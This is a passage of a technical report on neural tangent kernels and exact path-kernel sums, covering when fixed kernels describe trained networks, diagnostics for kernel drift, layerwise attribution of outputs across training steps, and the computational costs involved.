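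NFT-K's digit networks have 256 units per layer, so they fall on the feature-learning side even by this standard. They also trained on far more data, since MNIST has 60,000 training images. Vyas and colleagues note that the equivalence with a kernel applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, whereas in nearly all practical networks it is much smaller.

Making a network wider can increase its test error. Vyas and colleagues found that when a convolutional network was trained on 4,000 images, its test error first fell as the width grew, then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. At moderate widths, the network did better than the kernel because it did not behave like the kernel.

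### Depth relative to width

Each layer adds random variation to the kernel, so a width that is large enough for two layers may be too small for 20. In *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Hanin and Nica (2019) proved that for random ReLU networks the variation of the NTK grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. If depth and width go to infinity together, the kernel stays random and also changes during training. The usual theorem doesn't cover this case because it holds depth fixed.

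A short calculation shows how large the effect could be for NFT-K. In a bias-free ReLU network of width $n$ whose initial weights preserve the signal's average squared length, each layer multiplies the squared length by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $5/n$. After $L$ layers, the relative variance is

$$\left(1+\frac5n\right)^{L}-1\approx e^{5L/n}-1.$$

The output weights contribute the squared length of the last hidden layer's activations, up to a constant, to the kernel value of an input with itself.

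| Network | Depth divided by width | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| NFT-K, 10 layers of 256 units | 0.039 | 46% |
| NFT-K, 20 layers of 256 units | 0.078 | 69% |
| 10 layers of 10,000 units | 0.001 | 7% |

The networks for movie reviews have the same two ratios, 5/128 and 10/128. Even at the smaller ratio, about 0.039, one random initialization can easily give a kernel value 50% larger than another does.

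Much of this variation scales a kernel by the same factor for all inputs, so it would hardly affect a predictor that used only one depth. But NFT-K adds kernels of different depths, so a random factor on the layer-10 kernel changes how much that layer contributes relative to the others. Layer shares can therefore vary between random starts even if every kernel has the right pattern.

Seleznova and Kutyniok showed in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) that the kernel's variation grows exponentially with depth if the initial weights preserve or amplify the signal, but not if they are small enough for the signal to fade. They also found that the kernel of a very deep network can stay constant during training only if the signal fades.

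NFT-K's initialization falls in the fading case. Between two layers of 256 units, the Xavier method draws weights with variance $1/256$, half of what a ReLU network needs to preserve the signal. Apart from the biases' effect, the signal's average squared length therefore halves at every layer and falls to about a thousandth after ten. The whole kernel may then be steadier than the table suggests, because gradients with respect to the later biases don't shrink with the activations and vary less. But those gradients also carry less information about the input, so a constant kernel isn't necessarily a good one. Seleznova and Kutyniok's earlier *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) found that networks with vanishing gradients follow the kernel theory but quickly become untrainable as the depth grows.

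### Learning rate and feature learning

A fixed kernel limits how large the training steps can be. Under squared loss, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the error along an eigenvector of the Gram matrix by $1-\eta\mu$, where $\mu$ is its eigenvalue. If $\eta$ exceeds $2/\mu$, that error grows with every step. In the two-parameter network, the kernel value of the input 2 with itself is 52, so the limit is about 0.038. A real network can sometimes train successfully above the limit because its kernel may shrink until the steps are stable again. Fort and colleagues cite work showing that even infinitely wide networks can leave the kernel regime in this way, and perform better when they do.

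Lowering the learning rate brings a network closer to its kernel but doesn't remove the gap. Vyas and colleagues measured a scaling exponent of 0.333 at three times their usual learning rate and 0.262 at a tenth of the usual rate, compared with 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel. Fort and colleagues used the lowest learning rate that still let the network converge within 1,000 epochs. When they switched to this rate during the first few epochs, the network still clearly outperformed a linear model started at the same point, but the two performed about equally when the switch came later.

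Feature learning is the most likely explanation for what remains. It happens fastest at the start, when the errors are large. Fort and colleagues found that the kernel changed rapidly in the first two or three epochs and then slowly at a constant rate. The same early period determined where training ended. Two copies of a network that split in the first epochs and then saw the data in different random orders ended in different regions of low error, while copies that split later ended in the same region.

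Vyas and colleagues dispute that the kernel ever enters a slow phase. In their experiments, it hardly improved for the first 140 batches, about half an epoch. After that, each doubling of the training time lowered the test error of a predictor based on the kernel by the same percentage, which gives a straight line when both error and time are plotted on logarithmic scales. On ordinary scales, the same curve would fall quickly at first and slowly later, so the two studies' measurements are compatible. In both studies, the kernel keeps changing well after the first few epochs.

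An infinitely wide network can still learn features if it is scaled differently, as the first section explained. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) notes that such networks can outperform lazy ones.

### Cross-entropy loss

Because cross-entropy with ordinary labels pushes the logits towards infinity, how far the kernel drifts depends on when training stops. Nikolaou and colleagues found that, after an initial phase, the trace rose by about the same amount each time the training loss fell by a given factor.

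One remedy, mentioned in the first section, is to smooth the labels. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* proves that penalizing the parameters' distance from their starting values also works, even with ordinary labels. With this penalty, a wide network stays close to its linear approximation throughout training, with an error roughly proportional to one over the square root of the width. The proof treats the conversion of logits into probabilities as part of the loss, so the linear model approximates the logits rather than the probabilities.

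The result also gives the training examples' weights explicitly. For cross-entropy summed over the training set plus the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$, the trained logit of class $c$ in the infinite-width limit is

$$f_c(x)=f_{0,c}(x)+\frac1\lambda\sum_i (y_{ic}-p_{ic})\,\Theta(x,x_i),$$

where $f_{0,c}$ is the logit before training and $p_{ic}$ is the trained model's probability for class $c$ on example $i$. This is the Representer Points formula with the NTK in place of the last-layer kernel. Because the NTK covers all layers, one can split each term into layer contributions.

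Few classifiers meet these conditions. Ordinary weight decay is a different penalty, and *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* lists both it and large learning rates as breaking the correspondence with a kernel. NFT-K avoids the problem of infinite logits because it trains on squared loss, but the networks of Engel and colleagues do not avoid it.

### Using a kernel as a surrogate

A kernel can still be useful. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, describes the NTK as a practical tool for diagnosis and interpretation as well as a theory. A surrogate only has to reproduce the network's outputs on the inputs a user cares about; it doesn't have to explain how training produced them. Engel and colleagues' correlations of up to 0.88 support using the trained kernel this way, even though their networks violate most of the theorem's assumptions.

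Kaplan and colleagues make this kind of case for their superconductors. They define the distance between two compounds as the distance between their gradients in the trained network. By this measure, CeCoIn₅ is close to YbRh₂Si₂. The two share no elements, but physicists class both as heavy-fermion materials, in which electrons behave as if they were extremely heavy, and nobody gave the network this information. Kaplan and colleagues also found clusters that matched known families of superconductors, although they named the clusters only after forming them, and some had no clear identity. A few striking neighbors could be coincidences, so the argument would be stronger with a comparison of how often such pairs occur and how often they would occur by chance.

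The defense covers statements about the trained network's outputs and gradients, such as that the trained kernel predicts the "4" logit well and that layer 7's parameters contribute 30% of that prediction. It would take other evidence to say that layer 7 learned to recognize 4s, or that the network reached its answer by weighing training images with this kernel.

### Diagnostics to run

Three checks show which claim holds for a particular network. They need only a few hundred to a few thousand images. A Gram matrix for 2,000 images has four million entries and takes about 16 megabytes.

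**Kernel change.** Save the parameters before training, compute the Gram matrix $K_0$ at the start and $K_1$ at the end on the same images, and calculate the distance that Fort and colleagues use:

$$S=1-\frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_0K_1)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_0^2)}\,\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_1^2)}}.$$

The distance $S$ is zero if the two matrices differ only in scale, so the relative change in the trace is also worth reporting. $S$ can be small even when the kernel has changed in important ways. If the similarity between a 4 and a 9 falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while each image's similarity to itself stays at 1, the distance is only 0.11, but the weights that a predictor without a ridge needs to separate the two images fall from 5 to 1.25. The distance between the initial kernels of two random starts provides a baseline. For a layer attribution, one should also compute $S$ for each layerwise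 kernel, because a large change in a layer whose kernel is small may have little effect on $S$ for the whole NTK.

**Prediction agreement.** Fit one predictor with each of the three kernels, using the same training images as the network, and compare their outputs with the network's on new images. For the two untrained kernels, the prediction should include what remains of the network's initial output. Kendall's $\tau$ works here as it did for the surrogates. Fort and colleagues also count how often two models choose different labels and divide by the share expected if their errors were unrelated. With error rates $p$ and $p'$ and $C$ classes, that share is

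$$Z=p(1-p')+p'(1-p)+pp'\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}.$$

If two digit classifiers each misclassify 3% of images, $Z$ is 5.9%, or 590 of 10,000 images. If they disagree on 118 images, the normalized disagreement is 118/590 = 0.2. The network can also be compared with a second one trained from another random start. If the second network agrees with the first no better than the infinite-width kernel does, the kernel may describe the design well but still miss what is particular to the first network.

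| Kernels that agree closely with the network | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| All three | A fixed kernel describes the network on these inputs, and lazy training is plausible |
| Both eNTKs, but not the infinite-width NTK | Training may be lazy, but the kernel depends on the random start |
| Only the eNTK after training | The trained kernel is a usable surrogate, but training changed the kernel in ways that matter |
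| None | No fixed NTK is adequate, although exact formulas that follow the kernel through training may still apply |

The same network can be trained at several widths, such as 128, 256, 512 and 1,024, with the depth and data unchanged and several random starts at each width. In the usual parametrization, the largest stable learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so the rate needs to be chosen carefully. If the network is approaching the kernel regime, then as width increases, its kernel should change steadily less during training and its predictions should get steadily closer to those of the infinite-width predictor. Matching accuracy isn't enough, because a network and its kernel can have the same accuracy at one width and different accuracies at the next.

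The same test applies to the layer shares. Suppose layer 7 supplies 30% of the "4" logit at a width of 256 and 15% at 1,024, while the infinite-width kernel gives 10%. The theory may then describe much wider networks but not the one in use. If the trace's growth shrinks with width at the rate Nikolaou and colleagues found for their shallower networks, cutting it to a tenth of its value at 256 units would take about 4,600 units per layer.

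## Following the kernel through training

When no fixed kernel describes a network, we can track the kernel as it changes during training. The first section used the NTK to calculate how one small gradient step changes the output. Adding up these changes over all of training accounts for the trained network's output at any width, even if the gradients change a lot. A kernel that accumulates gradient inner products in this way is called a path kernel.

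### Domingos's theorem

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved this for infinitesimally small steps. Write $\Theta_t$ for the NTK at time $t$ and $\ell'_i(t)$ for the derivative of the loss on training example $i$ with respect to the network's output, which under squared loss is the error $f-y$. Then

$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)-\sum_i\int_0^T\ell'_i(t)\,\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,dt.$$

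To make this look like a kernel predictor, Domingos uses the path kernel $P(x,x_i)=\int_0^T\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,dt$ and gives each training example the weight

$$a_i(x)=-\frac{\int_0^T\ell'_i(t)\,\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,dt}{\int_0^T\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,dt}.$$

However, this weight depends on $x$. Suppose the network's output for a training image is too low by 0.8 in the first half of training and by 0.2 in the second, with each half lasting one unit of time. The training image's kernel value with one test image is 3 in the first half and 1 in the second, and with another test image it is 1 and then 3. Its path kernel value with each test image is therefore 4. But it contributes $3\cdot0.8+1\cdot0.2=2.6$ to the first test image's output and $1\cdot0.8+3\cdot0.2=1.4$ to the second's. Dividing these contributions by 4 gives weights of 0.65 and 0.35.

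An ordinary kernel predictor uses the same weights for every new input. If the weights could vary freely with the input, one could write any function as a weighted sum of almost any kernel's values, so calling a network a kernel machine would tell us very little about it. Domingos concedes in a remark that his weights depend on the test input. The objection doesn't affect the integral formula, though. The contributions of 2.6 and 1.4 are correct, and attribution needs only the contributions.

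*On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) tries to remove the dependence by moving the size of $\ell'_i(t)$ into the kernel. The weights are then $+1$ or $-1$, as long as no error changes sign during training. As Bell and colleagues later objected, the resulting function isn't symmetric, because it uses the training input's error but not the test input's.

The theorem doesn't support Domingos's further conclusion that deep networks mostly memorize their training data and compare new inputs with it, rather than discovering new representations. The formula holds for any differentiable model trained by gradient flow, whether or not it learns features, and any features it learns affect the path kernel through the model's gradients.

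### One training step, exactly

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, extended the theorem to the discrete, finite steps of real training and to networks with several outputs. They found that the kernel helps explain predictions in simple cases. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, derived a formula with no approximation error.

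Let $\theta_s$ be the parameters before step $s$ and $f_s$ the network with those parameters. Gradient descent on the summed loss moves the parameters by

$$\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s=-\eta\sum_i\ell'_{i,s}\,\nabla_\theta f_s(x_i).$$

Now connect the two sets of parameters by a straight line, $\theta_s(t)=\theta_s+t(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s)$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output at a test input $x$ changes along this line at the rate $\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_s(t)}(x)\cdot(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s)$. Integrating that rate gives the whole change:

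$$f_{s+1}(x)-f_s(x)=\bar g_s(x)\cdot(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s),\qquad \bar g_s(x)=\int_0^1\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_s(t)}(x)\,dt.$$

Here $\bar g_s(x)$ is the average gradient at the test input over the step. Substituting the gradient descent update and adding up all $N$ steps gives the exact result,

$$f_N(x)=f_0(x)-\eta\sum_{s=0}^{N-1}\sum_i\ell'_{i,s}\;\bar g_s(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_s(x_i).$$

The formula takes a training input's gradient at the start of the step, because that gradient determined how the parameters moved. It averages the gradient for the test input $x$ over the whole step, because the output at $x$ keeps changing as the parameters move.

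A small network illustrates this. The numbers here were calculated for this report, not taken from a published result. The network is $f(x)=a\,w\,x$, where $w$ is the first layer's weight and $a$ is the output weight, starting at $a=0$ and $w=1$. The only training example has $x=1$ and $y=1$, the loss is half the squared error, and training takes two steps of size 0.5.

| | $a$ | $w$ | Output at $x=1$ | Error $f-y$ |
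|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| After step 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| After step 2 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.84375 | −0.15625 |

At the start of the second step, the gradient with respect to $(a,w)$ is $(1,\,0.5)$. Its average over the step is $(1.0625,\,0.625)$. The inner product of these two vectors is 1.375. Multiplying it by the step size and the size of the error gives $0.5\cdot0.5\cdot1.375=0.34375$, which is exactly how much the output rises.

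Using the starting gradient for the test input as well would give a rise of only 0.3125 and a final output of 0.8125. Keeping the initial kernel throughout would give a final output of 0.75. Updating the kernel at each step therefore removes most of the fixed kernel's error, and averaging within the step removes the rest. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) reports the same pattern in real networks, where summing linear approximations over training was orders of magnitude more accurate than using a single approximation at initialization.

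Bell and colleagues make the kernel symmetric despite this different treatment by attaching a hidden marker to each input that records whether it is a training or a test input. The result is a proper kernel on marked inputs, but an image's similarity to itself depends on how each copy is marked. In the second step of the example, the kernel value of the input 1 with itself is 1.25 if both copies are marked as training inputs, 1.375 if only one is, and about 1.526 if neither is. These differences disappear as the steps shrink.

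### When the example weights are constant

So far, each training step has its own set of example weights. Bell and colleagues show that cross-entropy loss allows a single set for all of training if the network's output is taken to be each class's log-probability rather than its logit. The log-softmax, which converts logits into log-probabilities, then counts as part of the network rather than the loss.

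With $f_c(x)=\log p_c(x)$, the cross-entropy loss on an example is $-\sum_c y_c f_c$. Its derivative with respect to $f_c$ is $-y_c$, which is $-1$ for the right class and 0 for the others, however well the network fits the example. If the outputs were the logits, the derivative would be $p_c-y_c$, which shrinks as the fit improves. Squared loss has the same difficulty, because its derivative is the error, which also shrinks.

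The changing error hasn't vanished. It has moved into the gradient. With two classes and logits $z_1$ and $z_2$,

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_1=(1-p_1)\,(\nabla_\theta z_1-\nabla_\theta z_2),$$

so an example of class 1 that the network already classifies with near certainty has almost no gradient and contributes almost nothing to later steps. What the rearrangement gains is that the same factor now appears for training and test inputs alike, so it no longer spoils the symmetry. (The main text of the paper prints the final formula with the example weight included twice. The version in its appendix has it once, which is correct.)

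Logits and log-probabilities give the same explanation of why the network preferred a 4 to a 9. The log-softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit, so $\log p_4-\log p_9=z_4-z_9$, and one can subtract the sum for 9 from the sum for 4 term by term.

The leftover $f_0(x)$ must also be the same for every input, or the constant in the kernel predictor would carry information about $x$. Bell and colleagues ensure this by setting all the final layer's weights to zero before training, so a ten-class network starts with a log-probability of $\log(1/10)\approx-2.30$ for every class and every image. With zero output weights, no gradient reaches any earlier layer in the first step, so those layers contribute nothing to the initial kernel.

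Attribution doesn't strictly require either condition. One can add up an example's contributions over the training steps even if its weight changes, and list $f_0(x)$ separately. If training starts from a pretrained model, $f_0(x)$ is that model's prediction, and the sum explains only what fine-tuning changed.

### Numerical checks and costs

Bell and colleagues first tested the formula on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on three clusters of random points in 100 dimensions. They approximated the integral with 100 points per training step and reproduced the network's outputs to machine precision. They then trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits, saved its parameters after every step, and used 200 points per step. In this test, the match between the formula and the network's outputs depended heavily on the precision of the integral. Using a single point per step,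 which amounts to the earlier discrete path kernels, gave a visibly poor match.

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, found the same sensitivity in other networks. Their table gives the share of the network's classifications that the sum reproduced:

| Network | Task | 10 points per step | 100 points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | Cats and dogs | 99.7% | 100% |
| Convolutional network | Digits | 99.8% | 100% |
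| One-layer transformer | Addition modulo 113 | 74.8% | 100% |

The path sum is an identity, so its 100% agreement with the network only confirms that the code is correct and the integral is precise enough. Engel and colleagues' surrogates, by contrast, could have disagreed with their networks.

Following the kernel through training takes a lot of storage and computation, even for a small network. A digit classifier with ten hidden layers of 256 units has about 800,000 parameters, and training it for 100 passes through MNIST in batches of 256 takes about 23,500 steps. Saving the parameters at every step takes about 75 gigabytes at four bytes per number. With 100 points per step, explaining one output for one test image takes 2.35 million gradients. Training takes about 6 million, so explaining one output for each of three images would need more gradients than training did. For a model with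 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, saving 10,000 steps would take 140 terabytes.

### Splitting the sum by layer

Every term of the path sum is an inner product over parameters, so it splits exactly by layer, just as the NTK does. The contribution of layer $\ell$ and training example $i$ is

$$A_{\ell i}(x)=-\eta\sum_s\ell'_{i,s}\;\bar g_{s,\ell}(x)\cdot\nabla_{\theta_\ell}f_s(x_i),$$

where $\bar g_{s,\ell}$ is the part of the average gradient that belongs to layer $\ell$. The entries add up to $f_N(x)-f_0(x)$. Unlike the earlier table of attributions, this one needs no fitted weights and no matrix inverse.

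Adding up a layer's row gives an even simpler expression:

$$\sum_iA_{\ell i}(x)=\sum_s\bar g_{s,\ell}(x)\cdot(\theta_{s+1,\ell}-\theta_{s,\ell}).$$

A layer's contribution to the change in the output at each step is how far its parameters moved, times how sensitive the output was to them at the time. Someone who only wants the layer totals can calculate them from the saved parameters and the test gradients, without gradients for individual training examples.

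In the two-parameter network, the contributions are:

| | Output weight $a$ | First-layer weight $w$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Step 2 | 0.265625 | 0.078125 | 0.34375 |
| Total | 0.765625 | 0.078125 | 0.84375 |

The first layer supplies 9% of the output. Under the initial kernel, its share would have been 0%, because its gradient is $a=0$. The final kernel's value for the input 1 with itself is $1.125^2+0.75^2\approx1.83$, and the first layer contributes $0.75^2\approx0.56$ of that, or 31%. Neither kernel is a good guide to the layer's role in training, because the initial one predates the layer's learning and the final one reflects a sensitivity that the layer acquired only late in training, when little error remained to correct.

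The path sum also solves part of the scale problem with the layerwise kernels. Changing the units of a layer's weights multiplies their movement by some factor and divides the gradient by the same factor, so the layer's contribution stays the same. But a network that starts with differently scaled weights will train along a different route and may end up with different shares.

### Momentum, Adam and weight decay

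Bell and colleagues used plain gradient descent on the full training set in their experiments. Most networks are trained on small batches with more elaborate optimizers. Eichin and colleagues extended the exact formula to AdamW, the usual choice for transformers. AdamW keeps a running average of past gradients, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, and applies weight decay at every step.

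An example's gradient now keeps contributing, with decreasing weight, for many steps after the example appeared in a batch. Weight decay adds terms that belong to no training example and need their own column. In a transformer that Eichin and colleagues trained on modular addition with strong weight decay, these terms outweighed the training examples' terms towards the end of training.

AdamW's division by gradient size makes the credit harder to interpret, because the decomposition treats the divisor as fixed even though the training examples jointly determine it. Suppose one example contributes 3 to a parameter's gradient at the first step and another contributes 1. AdamW divides the total of 4 by its own size, so the parameter moves by one learning rate, and the formula credits three quarters of that move to the first example. Without that example, AdamW would divide 1 by 1, and the parameter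 would move just as far.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) covers the same optimizers but describes the network's expected output, averaged over the random choice of batches, with an error proportional to the learning rate. This is useful for studying how a training method behaves in general, but the exact formula for a network's own training run is more relevant to explaining that network's decision. The paper's theory also assumes smoothness that ReLU networks lack.

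### What the exact sum leaves open

The path sum's main advantage is that it doesn't require the lazy regime. Its contributions add up to the network's output even if the network is narrow, the learning rate is large and the features change greatly during training. None of the fixed kernels in the previous section has this property.

However, the sum describes how training produced the output, so each layer's share depends on the path the weights took, even when the final network is the same. If the two-parameter network had gone from its starting weights to its final ones in a straight line, the first layer's share would have been 5.6% instead of 9%. If $w$ had moved first and $a$ afterwards, the share would have been zero. Someone who has only a model's final weights therefore cannot calculate these shares or confirm them by experiment.

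Even for a single run, using a straight line between the parameters before and after each step is a choice. Bell and colleagues note that changing the parameters one at a time between the same two points is equally valid and gives the same output. In the second step of the example, moving $a$ before $w$ raises the first layer's share to 11%, while moving $w$ before $a$ lowers it to 7%. When steps are small, this choice hardly affects the shares, but the route from step to step still does.

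The order of the training examples has a similar effect. Suppose the two steps of the example used two identical images, one each. The first would contribute 0.5 and the second 0.34375, but removing either image, along with its step, would leave the same output of 0.5. The first image's contribution is larger only because it was used first, when the error was larger.

The path sum also counts only an example's immediate effect on the output. If training on early examples gave a layer a useful feature, later examples could raise the right logit more with each step, and the sum would attribute those larger increases to the later examples. Likewise, the first layer could contribute in the worked example only because $a$ had grown in the previous step, but the sum attributes none of that contribution to $a$.

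The full explanation is too long for a person to read. For the digit classifier above, one output is a sum of about 66 million terms, one for each layer, step and image in the batch. Adding up the steps and grouping the images by digit reduces this to a readable 110 numbers, but hides any cancellation between a layer's early and late contributions. Giving each layer's total for a few phases of training, along with the summed sizes of its changes, would show this cancellation.

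### Do the contributions predict anything?

The contributions agree with the network automatically, so only interventions can provide evidence that they are useful. In one of several interventions, Eichin and colleagues ranked the weights of a digit classifier by their contributions and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero, sparing the output layer. With 70% to 99% of the weights removed, accuracy was comparable to that of a standard method that retrains the network after each round of removal, and the outputs stayed closer to the original network's than that method's did. This is decent evidence that the contributions identify weights the network depends on.

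Their transformer for modular addition first memorized its training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly, a pattern known as grokking. The path sums suggested that the middle layers had developed a general method and that the outer layers then adjusted to it. To test this, Eichin and colleagues copied the trained attention layer and first feedforward layer into networks that were otherwise random. These networks learned to answer new questions within 200 steps and skipped the memorization phase. Copying the final outer layers into earlier versions of the transformer also improved its accuracy, while other combinations reduced it. The experiments support this account of what the layers did, but they don't test how much each layer contributed.

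The results for training examples were much weaker. On the linear datamodeling score, the retraining test described earlier, the path sum scored 0.06 for the network that distinguished cats from dogs, and TracIn and TRAK each scored 0.05, so all three are close to useless in this setup. On digits, the path sum did best when the retraining left out only 0.1% of the data, but TRAK did better than the path sum otherwise. Eichin and colleagues describe their scores as specific to one run and not causal.

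A fairer test would keep the training run the same except for the removed example. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for attribution in language models, includes such a test. It replays a training run with one sequence removed, measures the change in loss on 64 held-out sequences, and repeats this for 50 randomly chosen training sequences. The attributions should rank the 50 removals in the same order as the measured changes in loss. The models range from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to OLMo-3, with 7 billion. The changes in loss are so small that the test needs high numerical precision and training without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units.

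A path sum is not guaranteed to do well even on this test. In the two-parameter network, the only training example contributes 0.84375 to the output, and 1% of that is about 0.0084. Giving the example 1% more weight raises the output by only about 0.0065, because a larger first step leaves less error for the second. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) describes a line of work that studies the training trajectory to predict how a different training set would have changed it. MAGIC, which belongs to that line and differentiates through the whole training run, is the better tool for such questions, since the path sum divides up the run that actually took place.

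### Making it cheaper

Much of the computation produces detail that a user may not want. To find the contribution of a whole class of images, one can add up their gradients before taking the inner product with the test gradient, which gives the same total with far less work. Leaving out training steps saves more computation, but the result is no longer exact. Eichin and colleagues kept only the 60% of steps that most changed a digit network's loss on held-out images, and the sum still reproduced nearly all of the network's classifications.

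They used both shortcuts on 37 pretraining checkpoints of EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they simulated one training step on a fresh batch and divided the resulting change in loss among the layers. On average, the layers' shares added up to within 0.01% of the total change. Up to about step 60,000, most of the improvement came from the feedforward layers, and after that attention layers contributed more. But the 37 simulated steps are a tiny sample of the model's training, so the shares don't add up to the finished model's output.

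Training already computes the gradients that the formula needs for the training examples, then discards them. *Traceprop* (2026) stores these gradients in compressed form as training runs, which avoids the one or two extra passes through the data that many attribution methods require. An exact path sum would still need the saved parameters from every step, because it also uses the test input's gradients at each step, and nobody knows during training which inputs a user will later ask about.
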